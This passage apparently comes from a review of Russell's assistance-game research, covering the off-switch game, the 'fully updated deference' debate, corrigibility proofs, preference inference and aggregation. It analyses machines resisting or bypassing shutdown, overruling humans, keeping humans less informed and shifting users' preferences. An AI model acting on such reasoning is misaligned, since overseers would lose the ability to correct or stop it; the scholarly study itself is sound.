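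Neth also questions whether machines will value information. The standard result assumes that the machine maximizes expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. A machine that gives extra weight to worst cases may turn down free evidence, because evidence can mislead. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable, so a real machine can at best approximate it, and a sophisticated one would allow for the chance that it will update badly. These arguments show that the guarantee can fail, but not how often. Failures caused by unusual decision rules also require a particular kind of machine, whereas ordinary human failings are enough to produce misleading answers.

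Neth adds that a single failure could be enough if it were irreversible. He borrows a case from Russell's book in which a plan to stop climate change permanently turns the sky orange. A machine that is confident in the plan, but slightly unsure that people's answers would reflect their real preferences, could go ahead without asking.

The proponents answer that a machine should sometimes overrule people. Russell already made this point in his book with the example of a two-year-old in a self-driving car. Rohin Shah, a former doctoral student at CHAI, has defended assistance games on similar grounds, arguing that a well-specified assistant need not obey every shutdown order. A simple calculation supports him. Suppose the machine correctly estimates that its plan has a 0.95 chance of being good and that the human errs 20 percent of the time. Deferring to her gives her an average payoff of 7.4,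 while overruling her gives her 8.5.

Neth objects to that last condition. The off-switch game was attractive because nobody knows how to write down the correct reward function, and a machine that always deferred would make this less dangerous. If deference depends on the machine having a reasonable prior, designers must get the prior right instead, which is presumably just as hard. Shah's defence may well be correct about benefit, but it means we can't rely on the off-switch to protect us from the designers' mistakes.

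Russell's 2022 essay calls the machine's incentive to let itself be switched off "nonnegative", but that is true only if the human decides correctly, a condition he doesn't state. With a 20 percent error rate in the example above, the incentive is 7.4 − 8.5 = −1.1. He adds that the robot will "in general" defer to human control actions, which goes further than the theorem. Later in the essay he explains that people are irrational, and that a machine watching someone lose at chess might wrongly conclude that she wanted to lose, but he doesn't say how this affects the off-switch claim.

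### Fully updated deference

The best-known objection comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organization that works on AI risk. He calls it the problem of fully updated deference. Scott Alexander explained it on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), and published a short debate between Russell and Yudkowsky alongside it.

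Alexander illustrates CHAI's case for deference with a machine that gives equal probability to three theories: people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, its programmer lunges for the off-switch. The machine can now rule out blue paperclips, but it has only an even chance of guessing correctly between the other two. If it lets people switch it off, they will pursue what they really want, which should overlap to some extent with the machine's objective. If a million theories remained instead of two, even a slight overlap would be better than guessing.

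Yudkowsky objects that the machine has another option: it can resist shutdown, gather the remaining information it needs, and then act. In the original example, where the plan has a 0.6 chance of success, deferring to someone who errs 5 percent of the time has an expected value of 5.3. The expected value rises to 6 if the machine can learn the plan's true value in some other way and keep the decision for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted in 2016 that a second source of information could have this effect, and the dispute in 2022 was over whether it matters.

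Russell replied that the objection leaves out how a Bayesian machine learns. The machine starts with a weak prior over possible human utility functions, and its distribution gradually converges. Until it converges, the machine acts cautiously, asks permission and keeps observing. He complained that MIRI's diagram showed "absolutely certain and absolutely incorrect knowledge", which should never happen.

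This reply depends on the machine giving the person's true preferences some probability at the start, but that probability can be small. Suppose each choice she makes is twice as likely under her true preferences as under some rival theory of them. Ten independent choices then multiply the odds in favour of her true preferences by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If the machine starts with odds of a hundred to one against them, it ends with odds of about ten to one in their favour. If it starts by giving them a probability of zero, the probability stays at zero however many choices it observes.

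Yudkowsky answered that a machine can stop deferring before it reaches certainty, because it stops looking for evidence when it no longer expects to find any worth the effort. It can also foresee that moment, so it has a reason to protect itself now. The first claim follows from Russell's point, made in his essay of the same year and repeated in the debate, that a machine can average unresolvable uncertainty into a single definite objective. A machine that has run out of useful evidence can't resolve its remaining uncertainty, so it will choose as a machine with a fixed objective would, even though it may still be very unsure what people want.

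Russell also applied the off-switch theorem to resisting shutdown. In MIRI's scenario, he said, the machine's plan is to do nothing and keep observing. If that is guaranteed to be harmless, nobody needs to object. If it isn't, because the machine is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, the machine cannot be sure that people will allow it and should ask. This works when the human can judge what the plan is worth, as the human in the 2016 theorem can. But the value of "keep observing, then act on what you find" depends on things neither the human nor the machine knows yet.

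The two men also disagreed about how much error people could survive. Alexander argued that a machine would resist shutdown even if its final objective were only 0.1 percent different from the human one. Russell replied that if maximizing the machine's objective gave people 99.9 percent of the utility they could have had, that would be "probably way better than their own unaided efforts". This is true, but Russell measured the error by the utility lost, which assumes that the loss is small. An objective could match a person's on 999 of the 1,000 things she cares about and give no weight to the last, breathable air. It would be 0.1 percent wrong by a count of features, yet a powerful machine that pursued it could kill her.

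Yudkowsky expects the dangerous kind of error. He said that any learning rule people now know how to state would settle on an average far from true human values, and that maximizing that average would destroy everything people value. He did not prove this in the exchange, and Russell did not offer a prior that he could show was wide enough. Alexander declined to judge between them, but thought their disagreement depended on whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody could correct.

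Alexander had suggested that learning preferences only moves the difficulty up a level, because someone still has to write the rules for learning them and get those rules right the first time. Russell compared this to writing a square-root algorithm and proving it correct, which is real progress over guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agreed that it was progress towards a machine so good that nobody would need to stop it. But he denied that it helps people stop a machine that has gone wrong, because for such a machine "it's never the best course of action to let yourself be shut down". This further objection holds even if Russell is right about convergence.

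This distinction holds whichever of them is right about priors.

 

Convergence gives people a reason to expect that the machine will not need correcting. An off-switch is there in case that expectation is wrong.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The 2016 theorem assumes that the human knows everything relevant to the decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2025), by Garber, Subramani, Russell and three colleagues, drops that assumption.

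In their game, chance picks a state of the world, and the human and the machine each receive a private observation that depends on it. The machine then acts, shuts itself down, or waits for the human to allow the action or switch the machine off. Both receive the same payoff, which depends on whether the action goes ahead. The human is perfectly rational, asking her doesn't reduce the payoff, and both know the rules. The goal is to find the pair of strategies with the highest expected payoff.

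Their main example is about deleting files. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The machine has written either legacy or modern code, and only the machine knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

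If the machine always waits, the human's best rule is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0. The average payoff is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1. But if the machine runs legacy code at once and waits only when the code is modern, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. Garber and colleagues prove that the pair can do no better. So the machine bypasses a perfectly rational human half the time, although both want the same thing and the machine is not mistaken about her preferences.

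The machine waits only when the code is modern, so she can also infer the type of code from its waiting.

The old result still holds at the extremes. The machine can always defer without loss if its observations add nothing to the human's, and it never needs to defer if the human's add nothing to its own. However, giving the human more information can make the machine defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the machine always waits when she can see only the first digit, and the average payoff is 1. When she can see the full version number, the best strategy has the machine run one of its two types of code without asking, and the average payoff rises to 4/3. The payoff rises because her extra information allows a better division of labour, in which the machine asks less often.

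Communication has similarly mixed effects. If the machine can tell the human everything it has observed, it can always defer. In the file example, one message naming the code type would let her approve only the two good combinations, for an average of 2. If she can tell the machine everything she has observed, there is a best strategy in which it never defers. When communication is more limited, allowing more messages never lowers the best expected payoff, but the machine may defer less if it can send more messages or if the human can send fewer.

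The paper also considers a human who draws no conclusion from the fact that the machine has asked. Giving her more information can lower the payoff, which could give a machine a reason to keep her less informed.

The strategies maximize the payoff that both sides share, but Garber and colleagues point out that the payoff in a model may not capture everything the human cares about. Carey's worry returns if a machine avoids shutdown to maximize an incomplete payoff. Garber and colleagues, who include Russell, list games with many rounds as future work and cite the problem of fully updated deference as a reason to study them. They still treated the question as open three years after the debate on Astral Codex Ten.

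### What uncertainty can and cannot do

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, extend the signalling version of the game, in which the human sends the machine a set of her choices and the machine estimates her utility from them. Their results separate four cases:

| | Human decides perfectly | Human makes errors |
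|---|---|---|
| Machine is certain of her utility | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is never best |
| Machine is uncertain | Deferring is always best | It depends on the amounts of error and uncertainty |

Real people belong in the right-hand column, where uncertainty is necessary for deference but doesn't guarantee it. In 1,000 simulated games with 30 noisy choices each, a machine that kept only a single best estimate of the human's utility never deferred.

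Benavoli and colleagues also consider a penalty for communication. If asking carries any penalty, a machine that is certain of a person's utility never defers to her, even if she makes no mistakes. An uncertain machine defers only if the expected gain is at least as large as the penalty. In the example with a 0.95 chance of success, deferring to a faultless human raises expected utility by 9.5 − 8.5 = 1, so the machine stops asking once the penalty exceeds 1. A busy person who penalizes interruptions therefore gives the machine a reason to act without consulting her.

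Another difficulty arises when a person cannot compare two options, such as a safer treatment and a more comfortable one. If the machine forces her to choose, she may choose differently on different days. The machine will then treat her inconsistency as error, which weakens its reason to defer to her. The proposed remedy is to let her say that she can't choose.

For shutdown itself, they stop relying on uncertainty alone. They give a shutdown instruction lexical priority, which means that no amount of success at the task can outweigh it. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, takes a similar route, starting from Garber and colleagues' game. His machine adds up five scores, listed here from the heaviest weight to the lightest:

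1. deference, which is +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without approval or shutting itself off;
2. keeping the off-switch usable;
3. telling the truth;
4. avoiding irreversible effects;
5. doing the task.

Nayebi proves that if the gaps between the weights are large enough, the machine always waits for the human in a one-round game, whatever either side knows and however unreliable she is. In the file example, always waiting would lower the average payoff from 1.75 to 1 if the two couldn't talk. But his version lets the machine send messages, and one truthful message about the code type would raise the payoff to 2.

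Nayebi motivates the design with a theorem that no single reward function can make a machine corrigible in every environment of a certain class. These environments include catastrophic states that people consider bad but the reward function scores as good. The theorem therefore assumes a misspecified reward and doesn't rule out corrigibility in an assistance game whose prior includes the true reward function. Nayebi's own machine also maximizes one number, the weighted sum of its five scores, but its designers reward deference directly and above everything else.

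Nayebi extends the guarantee to many rounds, to machines that create other machines, and to scores that a machine has learned imperfectly, but only under severe conditions. The theorem requires each of three safety margins to exceed 2Bγ / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and B is the sum of the first four weights plus the largest possible weighted task score. One of the margins is smaller than the fourth weight, and B is more than four times that weight, so γ must be below 1/9. This means the machine must value a reward one round from now at less than a ninth of the same reward today. The theorem's upper limit on the probability of failure then grows more than ninefold with every extra round, so the theorem offers little assurance about a machine that plans months ahead.

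He also acknowledges that a corrigible machine need not be beneficial. His proof that people gain from such a machine assumes a vigilant human who switches it off whenever she expects its plan to do worse than a shutdown. He proves that no program can decide, for every machine and environment, whether the machine will ever stop being corrigible, although it is feasible to check a limited number of steps.

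These designs come closer than Russell's to what Carey asked for, because the machine's deference no longer depends on its beliefs about human preferences. They also come closer to the explicit prohibitions Russell distrusted in 2019. His loophole principle applies to any score that only approximates "the switch still works", since a capable machine may find a way to keep the score high while making the switch useless.

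### Verdicts on the objections

Russell's 2019 book acknowledged the problem of misspecification and explained what happens to a machine whose prior excludes people's true preferences. His 2022 essay made a prior wide enough to include them a condition of the claim that people benefit, but not of the claim that the machine will let itself be switched off. Nobody in these exchanges showed how to build such a prior.

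By 2019, the founding paper and the book had both accepted that a machine should sometimes overrule an unreliable human, which Shah considers a merit. Neth shows that when the machine is confident, a little human unreliability is enough for it to do so. The 2022 essay is less careful on this point than the book.

Russell rejects the objection known as fully updated deference. He accepts, as he did in 2019, that a machine with nothing left to learn has no reason to defer, but denies that this is dangerous if the machine began with a broad enough prior. His reply holds under that condition, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's complaint that people would be unable to correct the machine if the prior were too narrow.

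The proponents themselves have narrowed their claim to account for unequal information. Garber and colleagues showed that even a correctly specified machine may act without giving a rational human the chance to switch it off, if the human lacks some of the machine's information. The original theorem now covers only a single decision, where consulting the human has no downside and the human judges correctly and knows at least as much as the machine.

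## Can a machine learn preferences from what people do?

The program depends on whether a machine can infer people's preferences from their behavior. If it infers those preferences wrongly, it will help with the wrong things, however uncertain it was at the start. Quanta Magazine noted in its 2020 profile that people have long tried to understand what they themselves truly prefer.

### Wanting and failing

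Suppose a woman takes cake over fruit whenever someone offers her both. Three different explanations predict these choices. She might prefer cake, which is the obvious explanation. She might prefer fruit but be so bad at getting what she wants that she always picks cake. Or she might care about neither and take cake out of habit.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this problem into a theorem. They divide a person into a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all her skill and all her biases. Her policy π, meaning everything she would do in every situation, is then

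π = p(R)

Now define a reversed planner, −p, which does with any reward function what p would do with the opposite one, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). If this planner has the opposite reward function, then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

A competent person who wants R therefore behaves exactly like a perfectly perverse person who wants the opposite. Watching her for longer doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine already has her whole policy. Asking her doesn't help either, because her answers are part of her behaviour and the perverse person would give the same ones.

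Bayes' rule shows what a machine can learn when it knows neither R nor p:

P(R, p | π) ∝ P(π | R, p) × P(R, p)

Both explanations predict her behaviour perfectly, so no number of further choices would change the odds the designers set between them. In the earlier example of Bayesian learning, ten choices overturned odds of a hundred to one.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity can't single out the sensible explanation of a person's behavior, though scientists often use it to choose between theories that fit the data equally well. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and its reward function. Reversing both takes only a little extra code, so the sensible explanation and its opposite are about equally simple. Some absurd explanations are among the simplest. In one, the woman wants nothing and her planner produces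 the same actions regardless. In another, every mistake she makes is exactly what she wanted.

They also argue, without proving it, that the true explanation is more complex than these. It has to specify how strong each human bias is and explain why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. The results assume a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the true explanation is the shortest.

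Designers can simply exclude the perfectly perverse person, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that doing so requires what they call a normative assumption, a judgement about what counts as acting sensibly that observation cannot supply. Less absurd cases need such judgements too. A man who buys cigarettes every day may want to smoke, or he may want to stop and lack the willpower. People often agree about cases like this, so they must share some normative assumptions, and the paper ends with the hope that researchers can find a small set of them to build into machines. But Armstrong and Mindermann also cite studies that show the limits of this agreement, in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently and people changed their minds about which choice was rational.

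Russell's third principle is that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about human preferences. Behaviour cannot be the only source, because the designers have to supply some of the rules for interpreting it.

### Modelling the mistakes

In a 2022 essay, Russell warned that a machine that assumes people are perfectly rational might conclude that the loser of a chess game wanted to lose. He argued that the machine must take account of "the actual cognitive mechanisms of humans".

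Most current methods take only a small step in that direction. They use a model called Boltzmann rationality, in which people usually choose what is best for them but sometimes slip. The probability of choosing option c is

P(c) ∝ exp(β × E[U(c)])

where U is the person's utility and β measures how reliably she pursues it. If β is 0 she chooses at random, and if it is very large she almost always chooses the best option. The reversed planner is still possible in this model, because changing the signs of both β and U leaves every probability the same. Researchers rule it out by requiring β to be positive, which is a normative assumption, though a mild one.

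A more practical weakness is that the model treats mistakes as random, while people tend to repeat the same mistake. Suppose the man who buys cigarettes wants to stop, and the machine starts with odds of 100 to 1 that he does. If β is 1 and the better option is worth 1 more than the other, the model gives a man who wants to smoke a 0.73 probability of buying a pack, and a man who wants to stop a 0.27 probability. Each purchase therefore multiplies the odds that he wants to smoke by about 2.7. After ten purchases, the machine's odds are roughly 220 to 1 that he wants to smoke.

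The machine started with an excellent prior over preferences but still became confident in the wrong ones, because its model of behaviour did not allow for weakness of will. Observing more purchases would only make it more confident. Widening the prior, Russell's remedy in 2019, does not correct the error.

Russell's essay adds that people cannot plan every action through to its final consequences, so they commit to large goals, such as writing an essay, and break these into smaller tasks, down to individual keystrokes. At any moment a person is partway through many such overlapping activities. To infer why that person pressed a key, a machine probably needs a good deal of information about how those activities fit together.

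*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) recommends a more systematic approach called resource rationality, which explains apparent irrationality as a sensible use of limited time and brainpower. A chess player who can look only three moves ahead may make a move that leads to a loss eight moves later, even though she is trying to win, so the move is not evidence that she wanted to lose. The approach also explains habits, which save the effort of planning. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it might also solve the identification problem, since it limits the kinds of planner the machine has to consider.

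Armstrong and Mindermann considered the idea in 2017 and thought it would be extremely difficult in practice. They also objected that it assumes people's goals are roughly those of evolution. But the two papers are closer than this suggests, because the assumption that people are doing their best with limited means is itself normative, and Armstrong and Mindermann say a machine needs assumptions of that kind. It is still unclear whether this one is true often enough.

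Russell's answer moves the specification problem into the model of the human. Designers have to write down how wants become actions instead of what people want. This may well be the easier job, because one account of human thinking could serve millions of people with different tastes, and psychologists can test parts of it. But they can't tell by prediction alone which actions reflect what a person wants and which are errors, because rival explanations of the same policy make identical predictions. Russell's comparison with a proven square-root algorithm fails here, because anyone can check a square root by multiplying it by itself, but there is no similar check on whether a machine has correctly separated a smoker's wishes from his weaknesses.

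Russell's 2019 book already conceded that the theorems assume rational people and that real people are not even close. The 2022 essay treats this as a research problem and mentions versions of the assistance game with imperfectly rational humans. But as the smoker example shows, the essay's claim that people are no worse off with the machine requires a condition on the machine's model of how people behave, as well as the condition on its prior.

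### Which year's person?

Even a machine that could infer people's preferences perfectly would have to decide which ones to serve, because preferences change. In his essay, Russell asks whether it should help the person of 2022, the person of 2035, or some average over time. He finds it hard to explain how anyone could rationally let their preferences change, because their future self would then be less likely to pursue what they want now. But preferences have to change, since newborns do not have adult ones. Russell suspects that children acquire theirs by something like inverse reinforcement learning, adopting preferences that would explain the behaviour of the people around them.

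Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, gave the problem a mathematical form. All five authors were at Berkeley, and they include Russell and Dragan. In the basic assistance game, chance draws the human's preferences θ once and they never change. In the new model, θ stands for everything in a person's mind that affects her judgements, including her beliefs and emotions, and it can change at every step according to the probabilities

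T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

Here s is the state of the world and a is the machine's action, so the machine can affect what the person will want next. Each θ has its own reward function, and the same event can be good under one θ and bad under another. If no policy is best under every θ the person could reach, the situation is "normatively ambiguous".

The main example is Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. Showing them to him would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who wants more. He rates the first exposure at −100, but after it has changed him he rates each further one at +100. Suppose the machine adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them. Over H steps, constant exposure scores

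−100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100 × (H − 2)

Leaving him alone scores 0, so the machine converts him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximize clicks over time have an objective much like this one. That supports Russell's 2019 complaint about social-media algorithms, though it shows only that the algorithms have an incentive to change their users, not how much they change them.

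The obvious fix is to judge everything by Bob's original preferences. This protects him if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories, but if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the machine will keep him one and draw him back in if he ever recovers. The fix also does not always prevent the machine from changing people. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate the life once he had it. A machine that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, although he then rates every step at −10.

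Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a flaw in each.

| Objective | Whose ratings count | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores earlier objections, so converts Bob even in a single step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in early preferences, or make Derek miserable |
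| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the machine | Gives up on helping people improve on that path, and can still change them for the worse |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, provided the machine leaves the course of her preferences unchanged | Often allows the machine to do nothing at all |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, with no planning ahead | Makes the machine less capable, and can still favour clickbait |
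| Privileged reward | Those of one state of mind the designers consider correct | Designers must choose it, and pursuing it can lead the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Those of every state of mind the person could reach, all of which must rate the result at least as highly as inaction | May allow only inaction, as in Bob's case |

Limiting how far ahead the machine plans does not solve the problem either, because it removes some bad incentives and introduces others. Short planning can remove the incentive to convert Bob, since the gains come later. But the gains from clickbait are immediate, and only a machine that plans further ahead will take account of the trust that clickbait destroys.

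The examples are tiny, and they show that each objective can fail, not how often it would. They matter for Russell's program because the failures occur even though Carroll and colleagues give the machine full information about every reward function a person might have and how each action would change her. Uncertainty about preferences therefore does not cause the failures, and the program's usual remedy of gathering more evidence about preferences cannot remove them.

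Carroll and colleagues also observe that the same mathematics can describe a case in which the influence looks desirable. If a running club replaces the conspiracy theories, Bob dreads exercise until he takes it up, and many people would want the machine to encourage him. So one can't tell from the numbers alone which changes are legitimate.

Russell has a partial reply, because he defines people's objectives as preferences over complete futures. A person comparing whole lives can object today to one in which she becomes a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can express such wishes only indirectly. But this reply gives the present self authority over all later ones, which is also the problem with initial reward. In the paper's opening example, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and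 order her some. If her earlier preferences over complete futures determine what the assistant does, it must keep refusing for the rest of her life.

The basic theory does not stop a machine from changing people to make them easier to satisfy. Designers can forbid this, but the strictest prohibitions may leave the machine nothing useful to do. Under looser rules, designers have to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues remain "cautiously optimistic" because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of how to serve someone whose preferences change.

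Russell had already granted this critique, too, in 2019, when he called changing preferences a serious challenge to the very idea of provably beneficial AI. The 2024 paper is much more specific. Under the first principle, a machine should realize human preferences, and Russell and his co-authors show that several natural ways of completing that instruction fail in simple cases, which leaves the principle unfinished, though they haven't withdrawn it.

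### Is there a utility function to learn?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether preferences are the right thing to learn. A utility function gives every outcome a number, which implies that a person can rank any two outcomes or else finds them equally good. Their counterexample is someone choosing between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may find neither option better without finding them equally good. If she did find them equally good, offering her another hundred dollars to move would be enough to persuade her, and it probably wouldn't be.

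This objection alone would not defeat the program. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention several ways to represent incomplete preferences, such as giving an outcome a range of values or scoring it separately for each thing the person cares about. Russell could adopt any of these, but he would have to redo the theorems, which compute expected values from a single number for each outcome.

More expressive theories of what people want also make it harder to identify their preferences from their behavior. The usual reward function adds up a score for each moment, so it has trouble representing the wish to keep a promise, which depends on what someone said earlier. A utility function over whole histories can represent that wish, but it can also represent nonsensical preferences. If a shopper buys ten apples and then two oranges, the machine could infer that she likes apples more, or that she assigns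 a value of 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases and 0 to everything else.

Their deeper complaint is that people construct preferences from reasons and values, such as honesty or beauty, and may do so differently in different settings. A record of what someone chose leaves out why she chose it, so it is a poor guide to what she would want in a new situation. They suggest modelling a decision in three stages, in which a person evaluates the options by each of her values, weighs those values against one another where she can, and then decides. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that interacting with a machine also helps construct preferences. Measuring how well a machine satisfies people's preferences therefore cannot show whether it respected those people or shaped them.

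Instead of preferences, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would give machines standards that suit their social roles and that the people affected would negotiate. A general assistant would try to meet the ideal of a good assistant. They would still let machines learn a reward function for narrow jobs such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost. This is close to Russell's view that the standard model is acceptable where people can specify their objectives completely.

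Role standards can forbid an assistant from cultivating wishes in the person it serves, which a goal of satisfying preferences cannot do. But the earlier problems remain. "Be a good assistant" does not settle whether the machine should order Alice's fast food. If the machine learns the standard from what people say and do, it still needs assumptions about how to interpret their words and actions. If designers write the standard out as rules, Russell's loophole principle applies. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their proposal as a research agenda and do not claim a decisive argument for it.

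*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) directs the objection at assistance games. A machine in such a game assumes that a person has a utility function but is uncertain which one. In 2019, Russell advised designers to exclude nothing that is logically possible. A person without a utility function is possible, so by his own standard the machine's prior is too narrow. The machine can only look for the utility function that best fits such a person's choices, and it will treat whatever doesn't fit as error.

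Spizzirri considers Russell's approach a real improvement over machines with fixed targets, but he thinks any fixed way of representing values will fail as machines become more capable. He points to three problems that make one another worse. Facts about behaviour don't determine what ought to happen, human values are plural and often have no common measure, and a powerful machine changes the world in which words like "consent" got their meaning. Much of his argument rests on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that some values cannot be weighed on one scale. Berlin's view is influential but contested, and even if it is right, a utility function might approximate a person's values well enough for many purposes. Spizzirri says he has not proved that every fixed approach must fail.

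Spizzirri instead proposes a machine whose own values develop through continuing social interaction. He and Russell disagree about what to build, since Russell does not want machines to adopt people's preferences as their own. A machine that develops its own values might understand people better, but those values might be bad. Spizzirri leaves open whether anyone can build the machine he proposes.

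Russell's restatements do not answer this objection. His 2022 essay and 2023 lecture both allow for people who do not know their own preferences, but neither explains what a machine should do when a person has no preference. Both came before *Beyond Preferences*, so they are not replies to it, although philosophers had been writing about incomparable values for decades. The closest verdict on how they treat the objection is *set aside*.

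Some of this criticism comes from people close to the program. Micah Carroll led the paper with Russell on changing preferences and also co-wrote *Beyond Preferences* with three others. Russell did not co-write that second paper and has not adopted its proposal to replace preferences with role standards. Armstrong and Mindermann worked in Oxford and Toronto, but thanked Russell and Hadfield-Menell in their acknowledgements. Spizzirri, at Belmont University, is outside the group.

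## Whose preferences should the machine serve?

Even a machine that knew exactly what each person wanted would have to decide what to do when people want different things. This question doesn't arise in the basic assistance game, which has only one human, whose payoff is also the machine's. The usual answer is that the machine should maximize everyone's combined preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list this as a separate assumption from the theory of serving one person. Researchers were working on the problem before Russell's book came out. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) warns that serving even one person is very difficult, and that assistance games "have only begun to address it".

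### Ann and Ben

Suppose a machine must choose between two options that affect two people.

| | Value to Ann | Value to Ben | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option X | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Option Y | 0 | 6 | 6 |

A machine that maximizes the sum picks X. But if it learns the values by asking, Ben can claim that Y is worth 20 to him, and the machine will pick Y. Ben gains 6, Ann loses 10, and together they are 4 worse off. Any claim above 10 would have worked. Ann can reply by claiming 30, and soon their claims no longer reflect how much either of them cares.

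In the one-person game, the human has a reason to teach the machine well because the two share a payoff. When the machine serves several people, a person who doesn't share its payoff has a reason to mislead it by exaggerating how much they care about an outcome. The machine could discount claims of strong preference, but then it would also discount an honest person who cares a great deal.

Honesty would not settle the matter either. A utility function inferred from someone's choices has no natural unit. If we double all of Ben's numbers, they predict the same choices, but Y is now worth 12, which is more than X. The machine therefore needs a way to compare Ann's gains with Ben's, and their behaviour alone doesn't provide one.

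Some preferences are also about other people. If Ben would gain 12 units of well-being from seeing Ann lose something she values at 10, a machine that maximizes their total well-being would take it away from her. If he is merely envious, and a gift worth 10 to Ann would make him 12 units worse off, the machine would withhold the gift.

Serving several people also undermines the off-switch theorem, which assumes that the person at the switch has the same payoff as the machine. Suppose a plan is worth +10 to Ann and −1 to Ben, and Ben holds the switch. He will press it, but the plan is worth +9 to the two of them combined, so a machine that serves both has a reason to stop him.

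### The case for adding up

Russell starts from an argument by the economist John Harsanyi, whom Russell cites first among his sources on this question in the 2022 essay. Harsanyi made three assumptions:

- each person has consistent preferences over lotteries, and so maximizes expected utility;
- whoever chooses for the group does the same;
- if everyone prefers one option to another, the chooser prefers it too.

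It follows that the chooser must maximize a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, with no negative weights:

W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

The blog post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* concludes that a machine following any other rule can make a choice that is bad for every person.

For example, suppose a machine judges each outcome by how well the worst-off person does. It can give Ann and Ben 4 each, or toss a coin and give the winner 10 and the loser 0. Both prefer the coin toss, which is worth 5 to each on average. The machine gives them 4 each anyway, because the coin toss would leave one of them with 0.

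Many people would side with the machine here, and one of the main objections to Harsanyi is that a sum doesn't reflect how utility is distributed. The extreme case is a "utility monster", someone who gets so much more out of everything than other people do that a machine maximizing the sum should give him everything.

Another objection is that the theorem barely constrains the weights. A machine that gives Ann a weight of 1 and Ben a weight of 0 satisfies all three assumptions. Equal weights need a separate argument, and Harsanyi's was that you should choose as if you had an equal chance of being anyone affected. On the honest numbers, equal weights favour X over Y by 5 to 3, but someone must first put Ann's and Ben's utilities on the same scale.

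*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) shows that the fixed weights in Harsanyi's formula are also inappropriate when people disagree about facts. Suppose Ann is 90 percent sure that it will rain tomorrow and Ben is 90 percent sure that it won't. The machine can divide its time between them, which is worth 6 to each, or it can serve only Ann if it rains and only Ben if it stays dry, which is worth 10 to the person served and nothing to the other. An equally weighted sum favours dividing the time, by 12 to 10, but Ann and Ben would both rather bet on the weather, because each expects 9 from the bet. The paper extends Harsanyi's formula so that each person's weight can change as events unfold. It is debatable whether a machine should honour such a bet, since at least one of them is badly wrong about the weather.

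### Russell's reply on plural values

In his reply to Gardels in Noema, Russell also proposed a way to handle plural values. He wrote that a simple machine that maximizes the sum of everyone's utilities "necessarily implements exactly the plurality of values you describe". If an action affects only people in China, the machine's choice will reflect their supposed communitarian values, and if it affects only Americans, it will reflect their supposed individualism. He is right about the arithmetic, because people whom a choice doesn't affect add the same amount to every option's total and so don't change which option is highest.

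People care how others live. If an American wants people in China to be more individualistic, their way of life affects his utility, so his preference remains in the total. If the machine counts such preferences, those of enough distant strangers can outweigh people's own preferences about their lives, but if it ignores them, its designers have decided that some preferences don't count. Gardels had also called cultural sensibilities "incommensurate", meaning that they share no common measure. Russell's reply shows how adding up preferences can respect differences between people, but he assumes that a common measure exists.

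He did accept that if someone's deeply held religious belief requires killing you, your right to life wins "every time", and he said this puts an upper bound on the weight that such beliefs can have. But when preferences are added up, a bound on each person's weight does not guarantee that result. If your life is worth 1,000 to you and your death is worth 1 to each believer, then 1,001 believers outweigh you. Designers could make the weight so small that even billions of believers could not outweigh you, but then religious belief would hardly count in any other decision. Otherwise they need a right that no sum can override, which goes beyond the first principle's instruction to maximize the realization of preferences.

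Harsanyi instead left antisocial preferences such as sadism and envy out of the sum. Russell has not settled on a general rule. His 2022 essay lists evil people's preferences, the wish to have more than others, and comparisons of different people's preferences as open research problems.

### Making it costly to mislead

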